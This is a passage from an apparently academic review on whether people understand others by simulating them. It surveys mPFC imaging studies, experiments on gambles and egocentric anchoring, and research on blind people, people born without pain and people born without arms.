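If ventral mPFC activity means that people are using themselves as a stand-in for the other person, it should be weaker when they answer for a good friend whose views and tastes differ from theirs than when they answer for a like-minded stranger.

Krienen, Tu and Buckner (2010), in *Clan mentality*, found that regions along the frontal midline respond to how close we are to someone rather than how similar they are to us. They ran four fMRI experiments with 98 participants in total. The first located the regions by testing which ones respond to personal judgments. In the second, participants judged themselves, as well as actual friends and strangers who did or did not share their views. The regions responded more to oneself and to friends than to strangers, whether or not the friends had similar views. The third experiment left out friends, in case they had hidden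 a smaller effect of similarity, but similarity still made no difference. In the fourth, dissimilar friends produced a stronger response than similar strangers.

Krienen and colleagues suggest that these regions help to assess how much a person matters to us. This would explain why the 2006 experiment could not separate similarity from liking. A simulationist might answer that people simulate their friends more carefully than they simulate strangers, and adjust the inputs to fit what they know about those friends. That may be true, but a simulationist who says so gives up the prediction that made the scans a test of simulation, that people should consult themselves more about those who are like them.

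The effect of similarity continued to appear in the literature, however. Schurz, Kogler and colleagues (2015), in *Differentiating Self-Projection from Simulation during Mentalizing*, asked 24 students in Salzburg which of two colours they preferred, and which a typical student of their own sex or a typical retiree of the opposite sex would prefer. The students were not judging friends. Some pairs were clearly different colours, such as green and blue, and others were two hues of one colour.

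The researchers used hues to separate simulation from theory. A student can have a theory about who likes blue and who likes green, but she is less likely to have one about two greens that she can tell apart but has no separate names for. The obvious way to predict someone else's choice between those greens is to look at them and notice which she likes better herself. The researchers therefore expected the regions involved in thinking about oneself to respond to the other student mainly when the choice was between hues.

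Participants' answers partly fitted this. When they chose between two hues, their choice for the other student matched their own preference almost 80% of the time. Their choice for the retiree matched it about 50% of the time, as it would if the two were unrelated. The difference between student and retiree was smaller when the colours were clearly different.

The scans gave no sign that the ventral mPFC distinguished more strongly between the student and the retiree where simulation should have been most useful. With clearly different colours, this region responded more to the student than to the retiree, as did the precuneus, a region further back on the midline. With two hues, only the precuneus showed this difference. However, a direct comparison found no significant difference between the two kinds of pair, so the results do not show that the ventral effect depends on having different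 colours.

Schurz and colleagues conclude that people project their own preferences in many situations, whether or not a theory is available, and that projection is broader than simulation. For example, a student who knows that she prefers blue can reason that other students are like her and so probably prefer blue too. She has projected her preference by using it as evidence, without simulating the other students by running part of her own mind on pretend inputs. A brain scan that shows her thinking about herself would look much the same whether she reasoned this way or simulated them.

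They also found activity in areas on the right side of the brain that help sort colours into categories. This activity appeared when participants predicted someone else's choice between clearly different colours, and it was about equally strong for the student and the retiree. The researchers think this suggests that people use theory alongside projection, as the hybrid accounts propose. The student and the retiree differed in age, sex and occupation, and the participants presumably knew more students than retirees, so the experiment doesn't show whether similarity or familiarity matters more.

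### A gradient from self to other

The broader difference between thinking about oneself and thinking about others has held up better. In 2012, Denny and colleagues combined the results of many imaging studies. They found that the higher the activity was within the mPFC, the more likely it was that a study had asked people to judge others rather than themselves, with no sharp line between the two (described in Isoda and Noritake, 2013, *What makes the dorsomedial frontal cortex active during reading the mental states*).

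This gradient runs from oneself to other people, not from similar people to dissimilar ones, so the results of Krienen and colleagues don't contradict it. In *Self-referential belief shares common neural correlates with general belief* (2025), for example, participants judged themselves, close acquaintances and public figures. The largest cluster of extra activity for self-judgements was centred on the ventral mPFC and the neighbouring anterior cingulate cortex. It extended into the dorsal mPFC, so even a strong preference for the self was not confined to the ventral part.

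Some studies that compared self and other directly, instead of comparing each with a control task, found either no difference or more dorsal activity for the self. The gradient is a tendency across many experiments, so a single participant's scan would not reliably show whom she was thinking about.

### Overlapping regions with distinguishable activity

Two tasks can raise a region's average activity equally and still produce different patterns of activity across its voxels. Researchers test for this by training a classifier, a program that learns to use these patterns to distinguish the tasks, and testing it on new scans. If the two tasks are equally common in those scans, guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

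In *Hierarchical systems in the default mode network*, Christian and Nastase (2026) used this method with 28 participants. In one task, participants paid attention to their own breathing and pressed a button whenever they noticed their mind had wandered. In another, they watched a video of someone doing the same exercise with closed eyes and pressed the button when they thought that person's mind had wandered. In two control tasks, they counted either their own breaths or those of the person in the video and pressed the button at every fifth breath. The researchers analysed the three seconds before each press in five regions, including the temporoparietal junctions (TPJ), where the temporal and parietal lobes meet on each side of the brain. They trained the classifier on some participants and tested it on others.

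| What the classifier had to tell apart | Regions where it beat chance |
|---|---|
| Judging one's own mind or counting one's own breaths | Dorsal mPFC (55.3%), ventral mPFC (54.2%) |
| Judging the other's mind or counting the other's breaths | Dorsal mPFC (56.3%) |
| Judging one's own mind or judging the other's | Posterior cingulate cortex (57.4%) |
| Counting one's own breaths or counting the other's | None |
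| Judging the other's mind or counting the other's breaths, after training only on the tasks about oneself | Dorsal mPFC (54.7%), ventral mPFC (54.0%), right TPJ (51.9%) |

The last row is the most relevant to simulation. A classifier trained only to recognise when people were judging their own minds could also recognise, slightly better than chance, when they were judging someone else's, so the two kinds of judgement share part of a pattern of brain activity. But the posterior cingulate cortex, another midline region towards the back of the brain, carried some information about whose mind was being judged. It did not do so when participants were only counting breaths, so the difference isn't simply that one task had a video.

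These accuracies are low. Even at its best, the classifier was wrong about 43 times in 100, although each guess was based on a few seconds of brain activity from someone whose data it had not been trained on. The result for the right TPJ is odd because the classifier failed there on both of the simpler comparisons in the first two rows. Christian and Nastase acknowledge the puzzle and recommend a larger sample.

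The common pattern may also have little to do with minds. In both judging tasks, participants waited for something that could happen at any moment and had to decide, without a clear sign, whether it had. In both counting tasks, they knew when the fifth breath came. A classifier could therefore separate the judging tasks from the counting tasks by how uncertain the decision was. Isoda and Noritake argue on other grounds that prediction under uncertainty is one reason the dorsal region is active during mentalising. Christian and Nastase themselves suggest that the shared activity may reflect a general capacity for abstraction.

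*Brain neuromarkers predict self- and other-related mentalizing* (2026) scales up the same approach, training classifiers on one dataset and testing them on others, which included clinical and younger groups. Besides whole-brain versions, the study trained four classifiers in each of ten regions, to detect thinking about oneself, thinking about others, mentalising of either kind, and the difference between self and other. It is sensible to test separately for what thinking about oneself and thinking about others share and how they differ, because a region can carry both kinds of information.

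*An attachment theoretical perspective for the neural representation of close others* cites a 2018 study by Thornton and colleagues, which found that people's patterns of brain activity for their own mental states are more distinct from one another than their patterns for other people's, including people close to them. This might suggest that we don't represent others' states as exact copies of our own, though they could still be less precise copies, as when someone imagines a friend's embarrassment less vividly than she feels her own.

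Electrodes on the surface of the brain measure electrical activity directly, with much more precise timing than fMRI, but researchers can use them only in patients who need them for medical reasons. *Electrocorticographic evidence of a common neurocognitive sequence for mentalizing*, published in 2022, sorted recording sites by whether they became active when patients thought about themselves, about others or about both, and by which kind of thought produced the stronger response. It concluded that the two kinds of thinking share an anatomical basis and a sequence of activity. This answers one worry about fMRI, that its slow signal could make two processes look alike even if their steps happened in a different order. But each electrode still records from a large population of neurons.

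Recordings from single neurons in monkeys show more separation. In experiments by Yoshida, Isoda and colleagues, reviewed by Isoda and Noritake, two monkeys sat face to face and took turns choosing between a yellow and a green button. Both received a reward if the one whose turn it was chose correctly, so a neuron that responded only to the prospect of a reward would respond on either monkey's turn. Some neurons fired selectively when the monkey itself acted, and others when its partner did. The "partner" neurons were more common in an upper part of the medial frontal cortex and the "self" neurons in a lower part, roughly as in the human gradient. These neurons responded to actions, and the task did not require the monkeys to attribute beliefs or desires. But they show that a region that looks shared at coarse resolution can contain different neurons for one's own actions and for another's.

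### From shared regions to simulation

It is well established that some of the same brain regions are active when people think about themselves and about others. To infer simulation from this overlap, one has to assume that the shared region carries out the process simulation theory describes, and that it does so when people think about others because they are consulting themselves. Inferring a process from activity in a region is safe only if the region does little else, and the mPFC has many other functions. It belongs to the default mode network, a set of regions that researchers have linked to a range of functions besides mentalising.

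Peter Carruthers explains the overlap by arguing that self-knowledge depends on the ability to read other minds, rather than the reverse. He thinks people use a single mind-reading system on both others and themselves. They work out their own beliefs and decisions from what they notice, including their behaviour, inner speech and mental images, much as they would work out somebody else's, rather than observing them directly. Some of his evidence comes from patients who have had surgery to disconnect their brain hemispheres. When experimenters showed the word "walk" only to the right hemisphere of one such patient, he got up, and when they asked why, he said he was going to get a Coke. His left hemisphere, which produced the answer, had not received the instruction. It had apparently interpreted his behaviour, yet he gave the answer as if he simply knew it.

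If Carruthers is right, the same regions should be active for oneself and for others, and a classifier trained on one should work to some extent on the other. Simulation theory predicts the same results, so they do not favour either view. The repetition experiment of Jenkins and colleagues is harder for him to explain. A single mindreading system should also be active when participants judge a political opponent, and should then respond less when they report their own opinions, but it did not. He could reply that participants attributed to the like-minded person the same opinions they then reported as their own, and that the region responded less because those opinions were repeated. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to match the answers for similar and dissimilar people.

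Memory is another possible explanation. A student who predicts which green another student will like may recall which one she chose herself a few minutes earlier. Schurz and colleagues mention this possibility, having found activity in the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, when participants predicted the choices of either the student or the retiree. Someone who recalls her own choice is consulting herself, but again this is closer to using evidence than to running a process offline. People also remember facts about their friends, which may partly explain why friends produce a strong response.

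*On the Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex in Self-Processing* defends the valuation hypothesis, which holds that ventral mPFC activity reflects the value or personal significance of what someone is thinking about. People usually care more about themselves and their friends than about strangers, so the hypothesis fits the results of Krienen and colleagues well. It also fits the correlation with liking in the 2006 experiment. Many of the questions in these studies were about preferences. To consider whether a stranger would enjoy a holiday, a person has to think about something enjoyable, and that may be enough to engage a region that computes value.

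Nicolle and colleagues proposed in 2012 that the ventral part of the mPFC tracks the values that matter for the choice a person is actually making, and the dorsal part tracks values she is only modelling, whether those values are her own or someone else's. People usually carry out their own choices and model those of others, so this division usually matches one between self and other. The two differ when someone chooses on another person's behalf, as when a guest who hates olives orders a pizza for a friend who loves them.

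*Similarity hypothesis*, a review of research on autism, sums up this finding by saying that the dorsal part is involved in simulation and the ventral part is not. Mitchell and colleagues had located simulation in the ventral part. They disagree partly because they define simulation differently. For Mitchell and colleagues, it means using one's own thoughts and feelings as a guide. For the review, it means working through a choice without carrying it out. In the example of Frank and his beer, the observer at home does both, since she uses her own decision-making and never goes to the café. The two interpretations can both be right about where in the brain she simulates his choice only if these two parts of simulation take place in different regions.

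An overlap can even arise because other people influence us. In *Learning-Induced Plasticity in Medial Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Preference Malleability*, Garvert, Moutoussis and colleagues (2015) used repetition suppression to measure how similarly the brain represents one's own valuations and somebody else's. Changes in the mPFC during learning predicted how far participants' own preferences shifted. A person who comes to like what her friend likes will represent the two preferences more similarly, without projecting her own onto the friend.

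Better evidence for simulation would link brain activity to the predictions people make. Schurz and colleagues cite a finding that people's predictions about others agree more closely with their own choices when the ventral mPFC is more active during the prediction. This links the region to projection, not just to thinking about the self. But it doesn't show whether people simulated the other person or assumed that the other person was like them. Behavioural experiments, such as those of Stuchlý and colleagues, can test this more directly by looking at what people predict.

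Brain damage can show more than a scan because it reveals what someone can no longer do. Isoda and Noritake describe a patient of Samson and colleagues with damage to the right inferior frontal gyrus, an area involved in holding back responses. He could work out what another person thought, but performed poorly when he had a strong conflicting view of his own. This suggests that setting aside one's own perspective is a separate step that can fail by itself. Someone who simulates other minds needs this step, but so does someone who uses a theory, because she has to give the answer the theory supplies instead of the one she believes. The patient's difficulty is therefore compatible with both accounts.

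### A political opponent is not a differently built mind

The liberal and the conservative in the 2006 experiment differed in what they believed and wanted, and perhaps in temperament, but both were young university students who, as far as anyone could tell, saw, remembered and made decisions in the same way. The retiree in Salzburg had also once been young and saw colours with human eyes. So when the dorsal mPFC responded more to the "dissimilar" person, that person's mind still had the same architecture as the participant's.

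The same holds for differences in upbringing. Mitchell and colleagues mention an experiment by Saxe and Wexler in which people read about characters from familiar or foreign backgrounds. An area of the mPFC responded slightly more to characters from foreign backgrounds, though the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

These experiments may reveal more about what people do once they have classified someone as different. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people who stop using themselves as a guide may fall back on stereotypes, which could contribute to prejudice. The scans don't show that this happens, and the experiments never tested how accurate the participants were. If this does happen, people would be overlooking real similarities, whereas the more serious risk with an octopus or a language model is that they assume similarities that don't exist.

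Groups are somewhat closer to an unfamiliar architecture. People say that a company wants to expand or that a committee believes a report, although neither has a brain. *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions* (2014) used fMRI to study such attributions. The mPFC tends to respond less to people who seem distant from us and to individuals whom participants see in a dehumanised way, which the paper gives as a reason to expect a weak response to groups. It also points out that a weak response could mean either that people attribute fewer mental states to the target or that they attribute just as many by a different method.

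A scan of someone thinking about an octopus would be just as ambiguous. A weak response could have either explanation, and a strong one might only mean that she is fond of the animal. Researchers have scanned people born blind and people interacting with robots. These studies at least vary the senses or construction of one of the two minds, but the scans still show only activity in the observer's brain, not whether she has understood the other mind.

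## When do people use their own choices to predict someone else's?

Unlike a brain scan, a behavioural experiment can test whether someone's thoughts about herself affect her predictions about others. The experimenter changes how she makes her own decisions. If she predicts what others will do by simulating them, anything that distorts her decisions should distort her predictions in the same direction. Her predictions should stay the same if she applies a theory instead, unless the theory includes the distortion.

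In *Deciding to simulate*, Stuchlý, Bavard and Gluth (2026) ran this test with gambles. They used a contrast effect, in which a middling offer looks poor after a series of good ones and attractive after a series of bad ones. They assume that people don't notice the effect, since anyone who did could correct for it.

### Distorting the predictor's own choices

On each trial, participants chose between a small sure gain and a gamble on a larger one, which left them with nothing if they lost. They first made 104 of these choices for themselves. One group saw mostly gambles with a high probability of winning, which were usually better than the sure gain. The other group saw mostly gambles with a low probability of winning. Both groups then faced the same 100 gambles of intermediate appeal. If the contrast effect occurred, the low-probability group should accept more of these than the high-probability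 group.

The researchers ran three online experiments and registered their hypotheses and methods in advance. In the control experiment, 266 people kept choosing for themselves. In Experiment 1, another 266 chose as they expected an "average, typical person" to choose. In Experiment 2, 199 people chose as they expected each of two imagined agents to choose. The risk-seeking agent would bet a day's income on a sporting event, often broke the speed limit, downloaded films illegally and put 5% of his annual income into volatile stocks. The risk-averse agent avoided such bets, kept to the speed limit, streamed films legally and put 5% of his annual income into a savings account.

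| Whose choices in the second stage | Did the low-probability group accept more gambles? | Correlation with own earlier choices (high-probability group) | Correlation with own earlier choices (low-probability group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | Slightly (*p* = 0.076) | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Average person | Yes (*p* < 0.001) | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Risk-averse agent | Yes (*p* < 0.001) | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Risk-seeking agent | No clear difference (*p* = 0.504) | 0.09 | 0.01 |

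The distortion carried over to predictions about the average person and the risk-averse agent, as simulation theory predicts, but had no detectable effect on predictions about the risk-seeking agent. Likewise, people who gambled more themselves expected more gambling from the average person and the risk-averse agent, but their own gambling was almost uncorrelated with what they expected from the risk-seeking agent. It made no difference which agent came first, so the distortion wearing off over time does not explain the missing effect.

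If people predict others with a distorted decision process, the distortion should be at least as clear in their own choices, but in the control experiment it missed the usual threshold for significance. The expected difference appeared in the first trials and then faded. Stuchlý and colleagues offer an explanation based on the drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence until there is enough for one option. The model separates how much someone values the options from which one she leans towards before looking at them. By this analysis, people who had seen poor gambles valued the new ones more highly, but they had also got used to picking the sure gain, so the two effects partly cancelled out. In predictions about the average person, the habit was weaker and the change in valuation larger, which left a clearer bias. This explanation is plausible, but different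 people took part in each experiment, so nobody has shown the two effects changing within one person.

The result for the risk-seeking agent is uncertain. The model's estimate of the difference between the groups in how they valued risk had a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.27 for people's own choices and −0.34 to 0.33 for the risk-seeking agent. The second interval contains the first, so participants may have carried over a distortion as large as the one in their own choices without the experiment detecting it. The evidence from the correlations is firmer, because the researchers compared the two agents directly. In both groups, participants' own choices predicted their expectations about the risk-seeking agent less well than their expectations about the risk-averse agent (*p* = 0.010 and *p* = 0.048).

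The researchers conclude that similarity alone does not explain the difference. Participants were more cautious than the researchers had expected, so the risk-averse agent resembled them more. But if similarity were the explanation, the more cautious half of the participants should have relied on themselves more for that agent than the bolder half did, and an exploratory analysis gave little support for this. People may find it hard to imagine being someone who speeds, gambles and buys volatile stocks, whatever their own attitude to risk. The experiment can't settle this because nobody asked the participants how similar to themselves or how easy to imagine they found either agent.

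A theory-theorist could also accept the main result. Someone who applies the rule "cautious people gamble only when the odds are good" still has to judge whether the odds are good, and the contrast effect may have changed that judgement. The bias therefore shows that people use their own sense of what an offer is worth, but not that they simulate the other person's whole decision. Stuchlý and colleagues think that participants may have used general knowledge to decide how cautious the agent was. They also found that the bias faded in participants' own choices but lasted throughout their predictions about the risk-averse agent. They take this as a sign that the predictions were not a pure copy of the participants' own decision process.

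### Starting from oneself and correcting

If people use their own choices to predict someone else's, they need some way to allow for differences. Suppose a host who likes very hot curry is guessing how hot a guest would like it. She might start at her own level and consider milder ones until she reaches one that seems plausible for the guest. Several levels will seem plausible, and because she starts from the hot end, she stops at the hottest of them. Psychologists call this anchoring and adjustment. It would produce an egocentric bias, meaning that people would judge others to be more like themselves than they really are.

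In *Perspective taking as egocentric anchoring and adjustment*, Epley and colleagues (2004) tested several consequences of this idea. Participants took longer to say that another person would perceive something differently from them than to say that the person would perceive it the same way. Their bias toward their own perspective grew when they had to hurry and shrank when they had an incentive to be accurate. It also grew when they were more willing to accept the first plausible estimate, as we would expect if people stop adjusting too early.

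Moving away from one's own viewpoint seems to take effort even when there is no prediction to correct. In *Unpacking mentalizing*, Poznyak, Rochat and colleagues (2025) asked 251 adolescents and young adults whether words such as "stubborn" described them or their best friend, sometimes in their own opinion and sometimes in the friend's. Participants answered faster from their own point of view and were slower to switch away from it than back to it. Those with better verbal working memory did better when they had to give one person's opinion of the other. These results explain why one's own view would be a convenient starting point, but they don't show whether people start from it when they could use something else.

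In *Neural correlates of anchoring-and-adjustment during mentalizing*, Tamir and Mitchell (2010) argued that people who start from their own thoughts when judging someone else must then correct for perceived differences. They looked for this correction in response times in *Anchoring and adjustment during social inferences* (2013). In three studies, participants gave their own attitudes and judged those of a similar or a dissimilar person. If people adjust step by step, judgements further from their own attitude should take longer. This was true for the similar person but not for the dissimilar one, which suggests that people start from themselves only when they think the other person is like them.

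Later studies also found that people take longer to rate someone else when that rating is further from their own, but did not always find that this was limited to similar people. In Rodríguez Aramendía, Esposito and Kaplan (2025), *Social knowledge about others is anchored to self-knowledge in the hippocampal formation*, 20 participants rated how likely they were to do things such as eat spicy food or cycle to work, then rated two fictional individuals and two groups, city people and country people. Participants took 3.12 seconds on average to rate someone else, and their slower ratings tended to be further from their self-ratings (*b* = 0.21, *p* = 0.030). They rated the individuals as closer to themselves than the groups were, but the link between distance and response time did not differ significantly between individuals and groups.

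*Testing the similarity-projection hypothesis using the reaction time paradigm* reproduced Tamir and Mitchell's pattern in two studies, but in a third the link also appeared for a dissimilar person. The paper suggests that people may project when they know little about someone, whether or not that person seems similar. This can't explain the gambles result, because participants there had the same amount of information about both agents. Wang, Simpson and Todd (2023), in *Egocentric anchoring-and-adjustment underlies social inferences about known others*, extended the account over eight experiments to people the participants already knew, so knowing someone doesn't necessarily stop people from starting with themselves.

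### Do slow answers show adjustment?

*Applying the DDM* questions whether response times are good evidence that people start from their own answers and adjust. In a drift diffusion model, a decision takes longer when the evidence for the options is nearly balanced. If two friends have similar tastes in films, one will expect the other to disagree with her mainly about films that neither feels strongly about, and those are hard to judge anyway. Her predictions will therefore be slower when they differ from her own opinions, even if she never started from those opinions. With someone whose tastes are very different, she will also expect disagreement about films that he plainly loves or hates, and those predictions can be quick. The model could thus produce Tamir and Mitchell's results without any adjustment, including the lack of a link between response time and disagreement for dissimilar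 people.

A better test would look at which answers people lean towards at different moments in a judgement. *Model comparison to dual-process accounts* points out that psychologists often describe anchoring and adjustment too loosely to model exactly, but that it distinctively predicts that the egocentric answer should dominate early in a judgement and the correction should come later. The stronger bias that Epley and colleagues found under time pressure fits this prediction. However, the general idea of insufficient adjustment is less secure, because *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people move in one direction away from an anchor, as the curry host does.

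Stuchlý and colleagues also describe an earlier finding that suggests a different process. When people predict someone's choices, their response times follow that person's preferences, even when their own preferences would have led to different times. A choice between two desserts may be easy for me because I hate one of them, but if my friend likes both about equally, I will be slow to predict what she will order. We would expect this if I replaced my preferences with hers and then worked through the choice. If I started from my own answer and corrected it, my response time should depend on how far her answer was from mine.

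### Overestimating agreement

*Default egocentrism* (Welborn, Dieffenbach and Lieberman, 2023) measured how much students projected their real political attitudes onto their peers. Students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) rated their support for 30 policies from 0 to 100, then estimated the view of the ordinary UCLA undergraduate. In the analysis, which covered 23 students, their own ratings correlated strongly with their estimates (*r* = 0.70).

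That correlation alone doesn't show a mistake, because some policies really are popular with nearly everyone on a campus. But students also overestimated support for their own position by an average of 11.4 points, compared with the actual mean rating in the sample, which is stronger evidence of a mistake. The sample is too small to measure UCLA undergraduates' views precisely, but Welborn and Lieberman's earlier work found a similar overestimate of 12.2 points.

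The students gave these ratings in a brain scanner, and the researchers trained a classifier to tell from activity in the default mode network whether a student supported a policy, opposed it or was neutral. After training on students' own attitudes, it correctly identified the attitudes they attributed to the ordinary student 39.7% of the time (chance was 36.2%). A classifier trained on the attributed attitudes identified students' own attitudes 40.4% of the time (chance was 35.4%). Accuracy was higher for policies on which students more often gave the same answer for themselves and for others. Welborn and colleagues suggest that similar brain activity for the two kinds of attitude may contribute to projection.

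The classifier may have learned to recognise each policy's topic and the answer that usually goes with it. It saw the same 30 policies in training and in testing, and some of them attracted mostly one answer. If thinking about health care produces a recognisable pattern of activity and most students support universal health care, a classifier that recognises the topic will often guess the attitude correctly. Such a classifier would also do best where students attribute their own views to others, because the same topic then goes with the same answer in both tasks. The researchers leave the direction of influence open, since students may also adopt the views they believe their group holds.

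### What people use instead of themselves

Sened, Phan and colleagues, in *Disentangling the effects of similarity, familiarity, and liking on social inference strategies*, distinguish predictions based on self-knowledge from those based on stereotypes or on knowledge about the particular person. People can also start from somebody else they know well. A student guessing what her grandmother's bridge partner thinks of tattoos might do better to start from her grandmother than from herself. *We Readily Anchor Upon Others* presents evidence that people do this, although they find it easier to start from themselves.

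Even a first guess about a stranger can include a belief about people in general. Seon and Chung (2025), in *Policy shaping based on the learned preferences of others*, had 43 participants choose between gambles and sure gains, then predict the choices of two partners they knew nothing about. On the first prediction, they expected the partners to take more risks than they would themselves (*p* = 0.0495, barely significant). This expectation must have misled many of them, because the researchers had made one partner risk-averse and the other risk-seeking.

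Participants soon learned from feedback how the two partners differed. In the last ten trials, which gave no feedback, they still predicted riskier choices for the risk-seeking partner and safer ones for the other. Because the researchers had set the partners' preferences, they could check whether the predictions were right. That was not possible in *Deciding to simulate*, where the agents were imagined.

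When people stop using their own choices to predict someone else's, their accuracy depends on what they use instead. Stereotypes can be less accurate than projection, as they were for the husbands and wives in Kruger and Gilovich's study. Knowing enough about the particular person works better than either, but when people know little, their own preferences are still useful. Stuchlý and colleagues cite work by Tarantola and colleagues in which people benefited from using their own preferences as a starting assumption while learning someone else's.

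A rough calculation shows how quickly that starting assumption should lose importance. Suppose two people's tastes correlate at 0.5, and the noise in each observation of the other person has the same variance as tastes do. A predictor who combines the evidence optimally should give the guess based on her own taste 57% of the weight after one observation, 21% after five and 6% after twenty. In at least some tasks, people seem to rely on their own tastes for longer than this would justify. Stuchlý and colleagues note that predictions often remain biased towards the predictor's own preference even after she has learned the other person's.

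People who have learned someone's preferences may still use simulation to predict that person's choices. Seon and Chung use the same formula for people's own choices and their predictions about a partner, changing only the number that represents attitude to risk. A participant could do something similar by imagining that she was bolder and then deciding as usual. The partners suited this method because they chose between the same kinds of options as she did and differed mainly in how much risk they would accept. If a partner had always chosen the option on the left, the participant would have had to notice that rule, because imagining herself as bolder or more cautious would not have helped.

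## Can people understand humans whose senses, bodies or brains differ from theirs?

A cautious person can imagine being bolder to predict what a bold gambler will do, but someone born blind has no experience of sight to adjust in this way. If people can attribute only experiences they have had, she should have at best a fragmentary idea of what sighted people learn by seeing. According to theory-theory, she can learn about sight as she learns about other things she has never observed. People who have always lacked an experience provide a cleaner test of these two views than people who lost it through illness, such as the patients with Huntington's disease.

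### Blind adults reasoning about sight

In *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases of Theory of Mind*, Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe (2009) scanned the brains of sighted adults and adults blind from birth as they listened to stories. In one experiment, the stories were about what someone thought or about physical representations such as photographs. In another, characters came to believe something by seeing or hearing it, or felt a bodily sensation such as hunger. In one example, according to MIT News' *Thinking of you*, a character saw a love letter from a boyfriend and felt happy.

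The blind participants predicted the characters' feelings as well as the sighted ones did. In both groups, the same brain regions, including the temporoparietal junction (TPJ) and the medial prefrontal cortex (mPFC), responded more to stories about beliefs than to stories about photographs or bodily sensations. These regions also responded about equally to beliefs based on seeing and beliefs based on hearing.

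Equal average activity can hide different patterns, so Koster-Hale, Bedny and Saxe (2014), in *Thinking about seeing*, reanalysed the scans of 13 sighted and nine congenitally blind participants. If a brain region distinguishes seeing from hearing, its activity pattern for half of the stories about seeing should resemble its pattern for the other half more than its pattern for the stories about hearing. The right temporoparietal junction (TPJ) showed this result in both groups, but the left TPJ showed it only in the sighted group.

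The result for each group on its own is weak, because it only just reached significance on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.03 for the sighted and 0.04 for the blind) and the researchers tested five regions. Pooling the groups gives a stronger result for the right TPJ (*p* = 0.01). But nine blind participants are too few to show that the two groups represent sight equally well, and the two papers count as one piece of evidence because they share their data. *Social cognition in the blind brain*, which pooled the results of many imaging experiments, found no significant overlap between the regions that early blind and sighted people use to represent others. This is weak evidence of a real difference, but it makes the similarity found in this one sample less conclusive.

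The task also required little knowledge of sight. Each story had a seeing version and a hearing version with the same outcome. For example, a character might recognise someone's handwriting in one and their footsteps in the other. Participants only had to judge how good or bad the character felt. They could do this if they knew, for instance, that he had found out his team had lost, without knowing how hard it is to recognise a face in the dark. Koster-Hale and colleagues say it is still an open question whether blind adults understand such details as sighted people do. The behavioural research they cite is encouraging, since it shows that even young blind children know that people can see things from a distance but not in the dark, and that blind adults know the differences between "peer", "gaze" and "gawk".

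Koster-Hale and colleagues think blind people learn much of this from what others tell them. A blind child who hears "I see your toy on the top shelf!" can discover that the speaker knew where the toy was without touching it. Most sighted people, by contrast, don't know how blind people get dressed or find their way around, and many underestimate blind people's ability to work or bring up children, even though they can close their eyes whenever they like. Most have never met a blind person who could tell them. Closing their eyes may even mislead them, because it simulates having only just gone blind.

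Learning from conversation seems to take time. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment*, gave false-belief tasks to children aged seven to ten. The 23 who were totally blind scored lower than the 60 sighted children, and the size of the gap depended on verbal ability. Koster-Hale and colleagues cite an estimate that blind children are one to two years behind on such tasks and catch up in adolescence. *Pragmatic Abilities in Children with Congenital Visual Impairment* reports more favourable results on verbal tasks, but many of its participants were old enough that it could have missed an early delay. Blind children are slower to pass even false-belief tasks that don't involve vision, perhaps because they miss the faces, glances and gestures from which other children learn about people. Deaf children whose parents don't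 sign can see these cues but are often delayed too, apparently because they miss the conversation.

People can still use their own experience when they have it. Koster-Hale and colleagues describe experiments in which infants tried on a blindfold and then watched an adult wearing one turn towards an object. Infants who had worn a trick blindfold that they could see through followed the adult's gaze, but those whose blindfold had been opaque did not.

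### Judging pain without having felt it

A few people are born unable to feel pain because the nerve fibres that normally carry it don't work. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, asked such people how much pain others were in. According to Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006), pinpricks, hard pinching and temperatures of 0 and 50 °C caused the twelve patients no discomfort.

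| What participants judged | What they could go on | Patients compared with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Situations described in words, such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller | General knowledge | No difference |
| Faces of people who might be in pain | The expression | Very similar |
| Video clips of accidents, such as a gymnast falling from a bar | The event alone, without any visible or audible reaction | Lower and more variable ratings |

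A likely explanation is that the patients had heard about dentists all their lives, so they could rate the drilling as very painful without knowing what it feels like. Few people had probably told them how much it hurts to fall forward on a treadmill, which another clip showed. Someone who has been hurt in other falls can roughly estimate that pain from those.

Among the patients, but not the controls, pain ratings were closely related to scores on a questionnaire about how strongly they share other people's emotions. Danziger and colleagues conclude that people who can't feel pain may greatly underestimate it in others when there are no emotional cues, unless they are empathic enough to compensate. Twelve patients are a small sample for a correlation, but the impairment in the third row shows that general knowledge did not fully replace the missing experience.

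In a later experiment, Danziger, Faillenot and Peyron scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 controls while they watched body parts being injured and faces in pain. Jarrett (2009), in *The empathic powers of those who can’t feel pain*, reports that the insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex became active in both groups. Other researchers had treated activity in these regions as a sign that observers were using their own pain circuits. The patients had never felt pain, so the activity must sometimes have another explanation, and Danziger's team suggests that it reflects how upsetting the scene is.

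A simulationist can reply that the patients were still simulating, but using a different feeling. The same regions respond to grief and to social exclusion, which these patients could have experienced. The patients with higher empathy scores also showed more activity in midline regions that help people take another's perspective. The review *Walking a fine line* names the ventromedial prefrontal cortex as one of these regions. The scans are therefore evidence against the idea that observers must reproduce the particular sensation, but they don't show whether observers need to have had some unpleasant experience of their own.

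In *How Do We Empathize with Someone Who Is Not Like Us?*, Lamm, Meltzoff and Decety asked people who felt pain normally to empathise with patients who felt nothing during surgical procedures but felt pain at a soft touch. Empathising with these patients' pain activated the insula and the cingulate cortex. Observers can evidently connect a familiar feeling to an unfamiliar cause, at least when somebody has told them about the connection.

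### Recognising movements one can't make

Watching someone's hand move activates parts of the observer's own motor system. According to motor theories of action recognition, observers recognise an action by covertly imitating it. Vannuscorps and Caramazza tested this in 2016 with people born without arms, who have never had hands to imitate with. According to the summary of this line of research in *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*, such people understand hand actions as accurately and as fast as anyone else, with the same biases and very similar brain networks.

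A follow-up, *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, partly revised that conclusion. People born without arms again recognised mimed hand actions as efficiently as controls. But unlike the earlier study, the follow-up also found evidence that simulating a movement with the matching limb helps when conditions make the action hard to recognise.

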